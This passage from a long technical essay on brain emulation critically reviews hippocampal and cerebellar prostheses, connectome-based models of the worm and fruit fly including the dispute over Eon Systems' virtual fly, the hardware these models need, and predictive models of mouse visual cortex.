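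With ten CA3 neurons and a memory of 100 time steps, the model would need coefficients for 1,000 possible single spikes and about 500,000 possible pairs, far too many to fit from an hour or so of recording. The researchers therefore summarise each neuron's recent spikes with a few smooth, decaying curves. With three curves per neuron, the model has 30 inputs and 465 products of two inputs, so it needs about 500 coefficients. According to the review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks for next-generation hippocampal memory prosthetics* (2026), removing unnecessary coefficients cut the number of free parameters by another factor of ten without reducing accuracy.

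Running such a model takes little computation, mostly because it has few inputs. Even with all 500 coefficients, each step needs about 1,500 operations, so a model with two-millisecond steps needs less than $10^6$ FLOP/s per CA1 neuron. With 10,000 CA3 neurons as inputs, the same formula would have 450 million products and need nearly $10^{12}$ FLOP/s. Most of those products might be unnecessary, but nobody can check without recording from the neurons.

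The 2026 review reports that the model accurately predicted CA1 spikes from CA3 activity in eight patients with epilepsy. The researchers tested it on data left out of the fitting, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether the timing of the real spikes was consistent with the model's probabilities. This is a reasonable test of the output distribution, but a model can pass it and still predict very little. Suppose a CA1 neuron fires whenever a particular unrecorded CA3 neuron does, and that CA3 neuron fires at random at a steady average rate. A model that gives the CA1 neuron a constant chance of firing will pass the test without being able to predict any of the spikes, all of which could be predicted from the missing input.

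### Improving memory while the hippocampus still works

In *A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory* (2011), Berger, Hampson and colleagues gave rats a task with two levers. A rat pressed whichever lever the experimenters presented, waited, and then had to press the other one when both appeared. During the first press, neurons in CA3 and CA1 fired in different patterns for the two levers, and the researchers could use the model to predict whether the rat would later choose correctly. When they stimulated CA1 with patterns derived from successful trials, the rats performed better than usual.

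A later experiment makes this result harder to interpret. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (2013) reports that patterns derived from trained "donor" rats also improved the memory of "recipient" rats that had never faced delays in the task. The recipients' own CA3 neurons had no part in producing those patterns, so playing back another animal's pattern at the right moment can improve memory without a device that turns the recipient's CA3 signals into the CA1 signals its own brain would have produced.

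In the team's monkey experiment, each monkey saw a sample image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. Stimulation while the sample was on the screen improved performance on difficult trials. Discover's *Augmenting Memory With A Neuroprosthesis* questioned whether the 2013 result depended on how artificial and repetitive the task was, and whether the device would help a monkey in the wild. The donor experiment partly supports that concern, because a stored pattern is most likely to be useful when the same situation keeps recurring.

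The human volunteers were patients with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, fitted the model to each patient's neurons. With stimulation, scores were 37 per cent better on a short-term picture-matching task and 35 per cent better on a later recognition test. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) calls the work a pilot study. It gives both improvements relative to baseline, so they don't measure what share of CA1's work the model did.

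The most informative control was random stimulation. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) report in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic ... of stimulus features and categories* that patients who received it did no better than without stimulation, and sometimes did worse. The improvement therefore seems to depend on the pattern of pulses and not just on a general effect of electricity in the hippocampus.

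Roeder and colleagues then tested whether stimulation could strengthen memory for a particular kind of content. They recorded from 14 patients looking at pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. For each patient, they derived a fixed four-second pattern for each category and removed anything the categories had in common. In a second session, the patients saw some pictures while receiving stimulation in the pattern for that picture's category, some with the pattern for a different category, and some with no stimulation. Between 15 and 75 minutes later, they rated how familiar the pictures looked.

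Sixty-seven combinations of patient and category had enough trials to analyse. Matched patterns significantly improved memory in nine of these and worsened it in five. Mismatched patterns improved it in seven and worsened it in nine. The difference favours matched patterns but is small. If matching had no effect and the comparisons were independent, a difference at least this favourable to matched patterns would occur by chance more than one time in five.

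Each comparison also rested on only about seven matched trials and 11 without stimulation. Roeder and colleagues put their statistical power at roughly 10 per cent, so they would miss a real effect of the assumed size about nine times in ten. When power is that low, statistically significant effects tend to look larger than they are. All nine improvements with matched patterns came from the six patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. That would make medical sense, but in the same six patients mismatched patterns improved memory as often as they worsened it. Roeder and colleagues conclude that their patterns were less specific to the categories than intended.

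### Assisting the hippocampus and replacing it

In another part of the 2011 experiment, Berger and colleagues gave rats a drug that blocked synaptic transmission in the hippocampus. The rats' memory got worse, and stimulation with the model's patterns restored it. Of the hippocampal experiments, this one comes closest to replacement, because the device made up for a connection that had stopped working properly.

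But the drug did not destroy the cells. The device affects the rest of the brain by making CA1 neurons fire, so it needs living CA1 neurons with intact outgoing connections. It can stand in for part of the link between CA3 and CA1, but not for CA1 itself. If CA1 died, surgeons would have to put the stimulating electrodes in the areas that receive its signals, and researchers would need a model of the signals those areas normally get from CA1. That model would need inputs from more than CA3. *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026) notes that CA1 combines signals from CA3 with signals from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region, and a model fitted only to CA3 omits the entorhinal signals.

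Later accounts sometimes describe the 2011 paper's drug block as a lesion. The review *Memory Prosthesis* describes the connections between CA3 and CA1 as "chemically lesioned" and says the device raised the rats' success rate from below 50 per cent to over 90. The text of the 2011 paper does not give those figures.

Another problem for replacement is that researchers need recordings of the working region to fit the model. Hogri, Bamford and colleagues (2015) point out in *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis* that few people would have their hippocampus recorded in case they later lost it, and that after the damage it is too late to make a good recording. Patterns from a donor might help if different brains use similar enough ones. The fitted model also can't learn, so Hogri and colleagues compare a brain that depends on one to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who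 keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

Berger's collaborators distinguish assistance from replacement. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients With a History of Head Impact and/or Brain Injury* (2022) observes that stimulation dependent on surviving networks may stop working as damage progresses, and that a true prosthesis must replace the hippocampus's output. None of the experiments described here replaced that output in an animal or person whose hippocampus was gone. *Advances in neuroprostheses* still calls the field "largely exploratory".

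### A replica of a learned blink

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps time and coordinate movements. If a tone regularly comes just before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink before the puff arrives. Damage to the relevant part of the cerebellum permanently eliminates this learning.

The tone's signal reaches the cerebellum through the pontine nuclei in the brainstem, and the puff's signal through the inferior olive, also in the brainstem. Both signals arrive at Purkinje cells, which normally inhibit the cerebellum's output neurons. Whenever the tone and puff coincide, the synapses that carry the tone's signal weaken. After enough trials, the Purkinje cells stop firing partway through the tone, which frees the output neurons to trigger a blink.

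Simeon Bamford, Ivan Herreros, Paul Verschure, Matti Mintz and their colleagues built a replica from this theory of the circuit. Because they did not need to fit it to a healthy animal's learned responses, it could in principle replace tissue that was already damaged. In the version described by Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues (2014), in *A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System*, learning changes only one number, a synaptic weight $w$. When the device detects a tone, it starts a signal that falls from 1 to 0.5 over 350 milliseconds. It triggers a blink when $w$ times this signal drops to 0.2. If the signal falls at a steady rate, the delay in milliseconds between detecting the tone and triggering the blink is

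$$t = 700\left(1 - \frac{0.2}{w}\right).$$

At the starting weight of 0.5, the formula gives a delay of 420 milliseconds. The signal has ended by then, so there is no blink. At 0.4 the blink comes at the last possible moment, and at 0.25 it comes after 140 milliseconds. The weight falls each time the device detects a puff soon after a tone, and rises when a tone comes without a puff. Once a blink comes early enough, the device ignores the puff that follows, as the real circuit is thought to do. The weight then rises a little, and the timing settles near the value the task requires.

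Herreros and colleagues connected a software version to one anaesthetised rat. Electrodes in the pontine nuclei and inferior olive supplied the input, and a stimulating electrode near the neurons that control the face produced the blinks. Anaesthesia prevents rats from learning or making these blinks, so the device must have caused all of them. The first blink came on trial 29 and the first well-timed one on trial 118. After 190 trials, the researchers played the tone without the puff, and the blinks gradually disappeared.

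The device detected only 38 per cent of the puffs and registered about 1.2 false ones per second. Background activity in the olive also happened to rise during training and fall afterwards, which could have produced some of the same changes without any learned association. When Herreros and colleagues simulated the experiment 20,000 times with the timing of the olive signals shuffled, a few blinks still appeared, but clearly fewer than in the rat.

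Hogri and colleagues then put a similar model on a chip and tested it in three anaesthetised rats. By the end of training, the chip triggered blinks on 45, 23 and 50 per cent of trials. On average, these blinks began 313, 342 and 169 milliseconds after the tone, and the puff was due at 300. Even for this one behaviour, the chip only loosely matched an intact rat, in which a learned blink starts 100 to 200 milliseconds before the puff, so that the eye is closed when it arrives. Rats also usually take 300 to 500 trials to learn the blink, whereas the researchers set the chip to learn it within 60.

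Unlike the hippocampal device, the cerebellar device has learned a new response while connected to a living brain. It replaced the cerebellum's role in determining whether and when to blink, which the anaesthetic had suppressed although the cerebellum was still in place. Hogri and colleagues expect detection to be harder in an awake animal, because its brainstem is more active and its movements add signals. In their terms, a brain that relied on this device would have retrograde amnesia, because it could learn new responses but would have lost the old ones.

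### A few channels for millions of cells

Hogri and colleagues recorded from three wires in the pontine nuclei and used a single electrode for the puff's signal. The chip reduced these recordings to two kinds of event, tone and puff, and its only output was a command to blink. It had one adjustable synapse, whereas Hogri and colleagues estimate that the real circuit, in a cerebellum of more than 100 million neurons, may use hundreds of thousands or even millions to learn the same response. Every command produced the same burst of stimulation, so the chip could not control how far or how fast the eye closed.

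Roeder and colleagues could stimulate at most 16 channels in each patient. Human CA1 has on the order of ten million neurons on each side of the brain, so even with every channel on one side, there would be only one per 600,000 or so neurons. Each channel also affects more than one neuron. Serruya (2017), in *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation*, notes that electrical stimulation is less precise than recording because current spreads through the tissue. In Roeder's study, pulses on each channel also had to be at least 50 milliseconds apart, while CA1 neurons often fire bursts of spikes only a few milliseconds apart. Because of these limits, the stimulation could only have coarsely approximated CA1's spikes, even if the model had predicted them perfectly.

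A device can be useful with only a few channels because many neurons carry overlapping information. Serruya cites evidence that as few as seven neurons in a cortical area can provide information useful for guiding behaviour. He estimates that a link between a brain and an emulation of it would need at least several hundred neurons, and probably thousands or tens of thousands to work well. These estimates are for a useful connection, which need not carry everything a region does.

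The tasks require little information too. In the lever task, the rat has to remember only whether it pressed left or right, which is one bit. A switch that recorded the first press and controlled the second would get every trial right, but it couldn't remember a route or an event from last week. Picking one picture out of four takes two bits. Very different systems can give the same outputs on tasks this simple. A fitted model may also rely on regularities that hold only during the test. Serruya raises this concern about an experiment in which researchers connected nerve tissue from a lamprey to a small robot, worked out equations for how the tissue turned inputs into outputs, and replaced it with hardware that ran the equations. The equations might describe the training conditions well without capturing what the tissue could do under other conditions.

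This makes it hard to get a hardware benchmark from either device. The cerebellar model of Herreros and colleagues updates every two milliseconds and does a few operations per update, or a few thousand per second. Detecting tones and puffs in the recordings would take far more computation than the model itself, because eleven channels carrying frequencies up to 3,000 hertz need at least 66,000 samples a second in total, with a few operations per sample. Moravec could scale up from the retina because he had a rough idea of how much of the brain it represented. Nobody knows what fraction of the cerebellum's work a single learned blink represents, so the cerebellar device's computation can't be scaled up in the same way.

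## The worm and the fruit fly: whole nervous systems with complete wiring diagrams

If a replica covered an entire nervous system, researchers would not have to estimate what share of the animal's work it did. The obvious place to start is the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. It can follow smells, respond to temperature and learn simple associations. According to *Optogenetic manipulation of neural activity in C. elegans* (2013), White and colleagues produced its connectome, a complete map of its neurons and the synapses between them, in 1986. The neurons look much the same from one worm to the next, so researchers can find the same cell in different animals.

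Forty years later, researchers have not accepted any replica as a match for the whole worm. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that models of the worm now reproduce specific behaviours, but that researchers have no standard criteria for judging models of whole brains.

Some of these models include a body, because a worm's movements change what its neurons sense. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes an international project that simulates the worm's neurons together with its soft tissue and the surrounding fluid. According to a 2018 overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, the team joined a body simulator called Sibernetic to c302, a framework for modelling the neurons. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, combines a brain, a body and an environment, and its simulated worm zigzags towards an attractant as real worms do. *From small brains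 to smart machines*, a 2026 review, describes a model of this kind that reproduces the neurons' shapes, their wiring, the signals between them and the mechanics of the muscles.

A realistic crawl is weak evidence that a simulated worm's neurons behave like real ones. Hundreds of thousands of different model circuits can produce a normal lobster pyloric rhythm, and crawling is also rhythmic, so many different circuits may be able to produce it too. A better test would compare the simulated neurons with the real ones.

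### What one neuron does to the others

A connectome shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but it doesn't directly show how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured these effects by activating neurons one at a time and recording how the others responded.

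The researchers bred worms whose neurons contained two added systems of proteins. One activates the neuron when light hits it, and the other glows more brightly when calcium in the cell rises, which is a sign of activity. They held each worm still under a microscope and activated a different neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, counting the effect of neuron A on neuron B separately from the effect of B on A.

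In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. The signal could have travelled through other neurons, so a pair could pass the test without sharing a synapse. In many pairs, the responses were too inconsistent for the researchers to call the neurons connected or unconnected.

Randi and colleagues then asked whether the connectome could have predicted these results. They simulated the worm's network, taking the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and inferring from gene expression whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. For each pair $i$, the simulation gave a change in voltage, $\Delta V_i$, which they compared with the measured change in brightness, $F_i$. They fitted a line $F = m\,\Delta V$ and scored the fit by $R^2$, which is normally

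$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (F_i - m\,\Delta V_i)^2}{\sum_i (F_i - \bar F)^2},$$

where $\bar F$ is the average response. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average response for every pair scores 0. The wiring-based simulation scored below 0. It still contained some information, since the pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones.

The simulation could have failed because its connections were right but their strengths or signs were wrong. For example, the sensory neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY by releasing a peptide, a small protein-like molecule. Randi and colleagues therefore let the strengths and signs vary to fit their measurements, without allowing any connection that was missing from the connectome. The agreement improved but was still poor. The simulation's assumptions about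 timing and nonlinearity could account for some of the remaining error.

### Signals outside the synapses

Neurons can also communicate without a synapse, by releasing peptides or other molecules that diffuse through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptors. Electron microscope images of the synapses do not show where these signals go.

To find out how much they matter, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*, which disrupts this kind of release. The mutants had proportionally fewer functional connections. Their responses were also closer to predictions based on the wiring, although the agreement was still poor.

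The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses. When the researchers activated it in normal worms, three types of neuron responded strongly, although the simulation had predicted that they would stay silent. In the mutants, these responses were weak or absent. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms, and all three types have receptors for peptides that RID produces. In a wider search, the researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that had a functional connection in normal worms but none in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely outside synapses.

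Neuroscientists had mostly thought of these chemicals as slow neuromodulators. In the worm, some of them evoked a response in under a second, about as fast as signals through synapses. Randi and colleagues caution that diffusion may work unusually well in such a small animal, and that larger brains might limit the speed and reach of these signals. Their genetically modified worms were also unusually slow, crawling at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms.

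### Why a worm can be harder to match than a retina

Models have come much closer to matching samples of retinal output than to matching the worm, even though the human optic nerve has more than 3,000 times as many axons as the worm has neurons. This is largely because experimenters know the retina's interface and can control all of its input. If a replica of one of the worm neurons that RID influences had inputs only for its synapses, it would miss signals that strongly affect the real neuron.

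If the component is the entire nervous system, these chemical signals stay inside it, and a replica may handle them in any way that gives the right outputs. But the interface then extends through the whole body. Its inputs include smells, touch, temperature and chemical signals from the rest of the body that depend on whether the worm has eaten. No equipment can control all of these at once the way a projector can control the light that reaches a retina. The outputs are the movements of a soft body, which affect what the worm senses next.

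The comparison is somewhat unfair to the worm models, since researchers trained the retinal networks on recordings of the cells they were predicting, whereas the worm simulation came mainly from anatomy. Randi and colleagues also built a model from their own measurements. For each response, they calculated a kernel $k$ that turns the activity $x$ of the first neuron into the activity $y$ of the second:

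$$y(t) = \sum_{\tau} k(\tau)\,x(t-\tau)$$

They used the kernels to predict which neurons tend to be active together in an unstimulated worm. The kernels gave better predictions than the wiring-based simulation, especially when the researchers drove the model through six neurons, although they had picked those six for working best.

### Measuring the worm's full input-output function

Some neuroscientists want to extend this approach to the whole worm. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, describes a plan in which researchers would activate neurons individually and in sets, image the responses throughout the nervous system, and build a simulation from the measured input-output functions. The worm suits this method because researchers can image and control all of its neurons with light. They couldn't scan the parts of a larger living brain separately, because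 the parts affect one another.

Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time, so their kernels can't show whether activating two together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. The 188 neurons in the head form 17,578 pairs. One activation every 30 seconds for 40 minutes gives 80 trials per worm, so testing each pair once would take about 220 worms. Testing each set of three once would take more than 13,000. Even then, each neuron would have been stimulated at only one strength, and the worms' states would not have been controlled.

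Proponents plan to combine data from many worms because they consider the worms' nervous systems largely alike in form and function. The atlas gives some reason to doubt this, since the same pair of neurons could respond differently from one trial or animal to another, and sometimes even the sign of the response changed. Randi and colleagues suggest that the worm's internal state, its recent history and individual differences in wiring all contribute. More recordings under different conditions might explain differences that come from state, but an average over hundreds of worms might not match any of them if the differences come from individual wiring.

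In the meantime, the atlas can serve as a test for smaller models. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core set of neurons that control forward and backward crawling. It activates each simulated neuron in turn and compares the resulting map of responses with the one from living worms. This checks the model's response to interventions as well as its normal activity, which a test based only on crawling cannot do.

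### A simple model of the fruit fly's brain

Mapping a connectome has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron, compared with about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. The FlyWire project has mapped the brain of an adult fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a simulation of 127,400 neurons. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with two equations for each:

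$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{rest})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

Here $v_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$, which rests at $V_{rest} = -52$ millivolts, and $g_i$ is the input it has recently received. The voltage returns toward rest with a time constant $T$ of 20 milliseconds, and the input fades with a time constant $\tau$ of 5 milliseconds. When another neuron fires, $g_i$ changes 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two. The change is positive or negative depending on the neurotransmitter the sending neuron probably uses. If $v_i$ reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

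Every neuron in the model has the same constants, whatever its shape or type. Shiu and colleagues took them from earlier research, except for the 0.275 millivolts, which was their only free parameter. Under the model's equations, a sudden input raises the voltage by at most 16 per cent of the jump in $g_i$. With the value set at 0.275 millivolts, a resting neuron therefore needs spikes at about 160 excitatory synapses at once to reach its threshold.

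The team tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the simulation, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire every time. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

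For each of 106 types of neuron from the brain's feeding region, they then compared the model with living flies. They activated each type in the simulation to see whether MN9 fired, and used light to activate the same type in flies to see whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of these predictions were correct. It predicted no movement for the other 95 and was wrong about four.

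The predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 neuron types, or 95 per cent. However, only 14 types moved the proboscis in living flies, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 87 per cent of them. Better evidence is that 10 of the 11 types predicted to move the proboscis did so, because a type picked at random would have had only a 13 per cent chance. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, 91 per cent agreed with experiment, or 84 per cent if this screen is excluded.

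Some of the model's correct predictions would have been hard to guess from the connectome. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons blocked the second group's signal. The model also correctly predicted that a class of taste neurons previously thought to attract flies to low salt would inhibit feeding on weak sugar but not fully suppress it on strong sugar.

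Some of the model's errors may come from its simplifications. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, but activating it in the model does not have this effect. Phantom probably inhibits a second neuron that normally inhibits feeding, so activating Phantom should remove that inhibition. In the model, neurons are silent until something excites them, so there is no inhibition to remove. Another type, Usnea, is necessary for normal feeding in living flies, but the model predicted otherwise. When the researchers interfered with Usnea's ability to process peptides, feeding fell as if they had silenced the neuron. Its effect may therefore depend on chemical signals that the model leaves out.

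Wiring predicts much in the fly and little in the worm, which has a four-hundredth as many neurons, but the two studies used very different tests. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in every pair of neurons they could measure. Shiu and colleagues chose well-studied pathways from the senses to movement and mostly asked whether a neuron would respond or affect a behaviour. They didn't expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate, and they cite the worm atlas as evidence that this approach will poorly model circuits with many signals outside synapses. Their model also omits direct electrical junctions and internal states such as hunger, so it can't explain why a fly that has just eaten may ignore sugar.

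### Training a model on what the circuit does

Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Michigan Public (2024) reports that they built a network of 64 types of neuron, connected as they are in the fly, and showed it video clips of motion. They kept the wiring fixed and trained the network's other properties to detect the motion. The model then predicted how neurons in living flies had responded to the same videos in earlier studies.

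The task supplied information that the connectome lacked, because many settings of the unknown properties fit the connectome but far fewer also let the network detect motion. This approach works well for a circuit whose job researchers understand. Shiu and colleagues note that it needs a clearly defined task and usually many more free parameters than their own model; one example of the approach has 734. For most of the fly's brain, nobody could define a task precisely enough to train on.

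### The hardware needed to run a fly model

Shiu's model needs little hardware by current standards. According to figures collected in *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026), the simulation software Brian 2 takes 4.4 to 14 seconds on an ordinary processor to simulate one second of activity. Wang, Theilman and colleagues moved the model to 12 Intel Loihi 2 chips, which have many small processors that communicate by spikes (*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, 2025). Ye reports that this version takes 0.054 to 5.8 seconds per simulated second, depending on how active the network is.

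Memory was a bigger problem for Wang and colleagues than arithmetic. They merged the synapses between each pair of neurons, which reduced 50 million synapses to 15 million connections. Each of the 1,440 processor cores they used had only 128 kilobytes for storing connections, but one neuron receives input from 10,356 others. The team let all the connections with the same strength onto a given neuron share one entry in memory, so that no neuron needed more than 165 entries. They also capped the strongest connections at about a tenth of the largest original value. Sharing entries works only because the strengths never change. If the simulated fly could learn, connections that began with the same strength would come to have different strengths, and each would eventually need its own entry.

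Ye ran a larger network on a single FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The network used a newer connectome of 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, which covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. When the network received images of handwritten digits, the chip took an average of 87 milliseconds to simulate 100 milliseconds of activity. Under constant bright input, which makes more neurons fire, it took 108 milliseconds and fell behind real time.

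To fit the network on the chip, Ye compressed the stored state of each neuron from 41 bits to 24. Only 42 per cent of the spikes then exactly matched those of the uncompressed version, but the total activity of the two versions correlated at 0.99 or higher. Ye also trained a program to identify the digits from the network's activity, and the compression did not change any of its 10,000 answers. The compressed model therefore replicates the uncompressed one extremely well if the outputs are overall activity or digit labels, but poorly if every spike has to match. These results compare two versions of the same model, and a living fly might differ greatly from both.

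The equations give a rough figure for the computation. The chip updates every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second. If each update takes about ten arithmetic operations, 166,700 neurons need $1.7\times10^{10}$ operations a second. Passing spikes along the connections would take only about 26 million additions a second if neurons fired once a second on average. The total is slightly less than the $2.2\times10^{10}$ FLOP/s that Baccus's network needs to predict 2,500 ganglion cells in one patch of retina.

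The retinal network uses its operations to fit recordings closely, while the fly model represents every neuron with the same two equations, so their operation counts do not show that a fly's whole nervous system does less computation than a patch of retina. The figure of $1.7\times10^{10}$ is enough to run the fly model in real time, but it would be a benchmark for the fly only if the model matched the fly. So far, researchers have shown a match only for a few behaviours and with a loose tolerance.

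### The dispute over the "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The company's chief executive also appeared to confirm on social media that it had uploaded a fly, according to *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a rebuttal by the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation research.

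Eon's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more cautious and describes the work as a combination of existing models:

| Part | Source | Role in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | Shiu and colleagues' model | Turns taste and touch signals into activity in output neurons |
| Vision | Lappalainen and colleagues' model | Sends activity to the brain model, with little effect on behaviour |
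| Body | NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints | Simulates the physics of movement |
| Walking | NeuroMechFly's controllers, slightly modified | Move the legs as in recordings of real flies |
| Links between brain and body | Eon's own choices, made by hand | Turn the activity of a few neurons into commands |

The simulation runs in a closed loop. For example, virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, and the brain model responds for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads the activity of selected output neurons, moves the body for 15 milliseconds, and updates what the fly senses. Two types of neuron control steering, another controls forward speed, and MN9 controls feeding. In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons work in groups to carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon compares its approach to predicting a car's movement from the steering wheel and pedals without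 simulating the engine.

The Carboncopies Foundation objects that the body model produces much of the behavior that viewers credit to the brain. The controllers can already generate walking and grooming, so they can turn a noisy or badly timed signal into a convincing step. The foundation compares the connectome to a switch that starts these routines, and argues that the environment was so simple that there may have been only one sensible action at each moment. Eon's description supports much of this. Eon says that controllers trained to imitate flies produce the leg movements, and lists hunger, learning and hormones among the things largely missing from the model.

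Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team made a similar point by connecting a simulation of the *C. elegans* connectome to a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. They fed signals from the body into the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The virtual fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that any random network connected this way might make the fly walk, and that Eon had not published enough detail to show that its model was more accurate than a random one.

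The worm-fly hybrid shows that realistic walking is no evidence of a realistic brain when a trained network controls the legs. It is less relevant to how Eon's fly decides when to eat. The feeding signal passes from identified taste neurons to MN9 through Shiu's model, and the shuffling experiment suggests that a random set of connection strengths would usually fail to transmit it. Eon's fly may therefore depend on the connectome for some of its choices and almost entirely on the controllers for its gait.

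Researchers could test this by keeping the body and controllers the same and replacing the brain with a shuffled connectome or a random network. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested a control of this kind to The Transmitter. For a fair comparison, they would have to choose new links between brain and body for each replacement, because Eon chose its links with the real connectome in mind. If the random networks also walked, groomed and ate at the right times, the video would be no evidence that the fly's wiring matters. If they walked but ate at the wrong times, researchers could attribute the feeding to the wiring, but not the walking.

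Passing that test would show that the connectome contributes something, but not that the model matches a fly. To test for a match, the Carboncopies Foundation wants researchers to compare the activity of the simulated neurons with recordings from living flies, including when the fly is not performing a task. For example, they could compare the neurons that track the fly's heading, or how activity changes between internal states. This is a stricter standard than isofunctional replication of the whole brain, which requires only the right outputs. But Eon tested so few inputs and outputs that many very different brains could have passed, and comparing the neurons inside would rule out most of them.

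Philip Shiu, who led the work on the brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon also says its results don't prove that a brain's structure is enough to recover all of an animal's behaviour.

Newer connectomes may reduce how many links researchers have to choose by hand. Rachel Wilson, a neurobiologist at Harvard, compared the earlier maps to "a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*. She and her colleagues have since published a map that includes the fly's connections to its body. It can help modellers identify which neurons should control which muscles, but they will still need recordings to find out how a neuron's firing rate changes a movement.

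The Carboncopies Foundation also asks whether an upload carries the memories of a particular individual. This is hard to test with current connectomes, because mapping a brain in this detail requires killing the animal and slicing the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues report that connectomes and recordings of neural activity very rarely come from the same individual. Without a record of what a particular fly had learned before it died, researchers would have nothing to compare the model's memories with.

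## The mammalian cortex and the whole human brain

Researchers have recordings and a wiring map from the same animal for one small piece of mammalian brain. In the MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), they showed videos to a mouse while recording from more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of its visual cortex. They then sliced the tissue and mapped it with an electron microscope. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of synapses in that cubic millimetre at 500 million, ten times as many as in the FlyWire map of a fruit fly's whole brain. A human brain has about 100 trillion, 200,000 times as many as the sample.

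The mammalian cortex is hard to replicate because of its cell diversity and signaling as well as its size. Researchers have used gene activity to sort the cells of mammalian brains into thousands of types. Long axons usually connect cortical areas in both directions, so an area's outputs soon affect its own inputs. Small groups of neurons in the brainstem release neuromodulators such as noradrenaline across most of the cortex, which can change the responses of many areas at once. The interface of a patch of cortex includes both the long axons and the neuromodulators.

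An engineer replacing the patch would also have to know which outputs matter, and neuroscientists don't agree on what most cortical areas do. Visual cortex is a good place to start because experimenters can at least control what the animal sees.

### Predicting how mouse visual cortex responds

Wang and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict the activity of neurons in mouse visual cortex while the mice watched videos that were not in the network's training data. The mice were awake and could walk on a treadmill, but their heads were held still. Their excitatory neurons contained a glowing calcium sensor like the one in the worm experiments, and a microscope scanned the cortex six or seven times a second.

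The network has four parts. One uses eye tracking to work out how the screen looks from the mouse's position. Another uses running speed and pupil size to estimate the animal's state, such as how attentive it is. A large shared "core" combines this information into 512 visual features at each point in the scene. The last part predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the features at a single point. In simplified form,

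$$\hat r_i(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{512} w_{ik}\, f_k(p_i, t)$$

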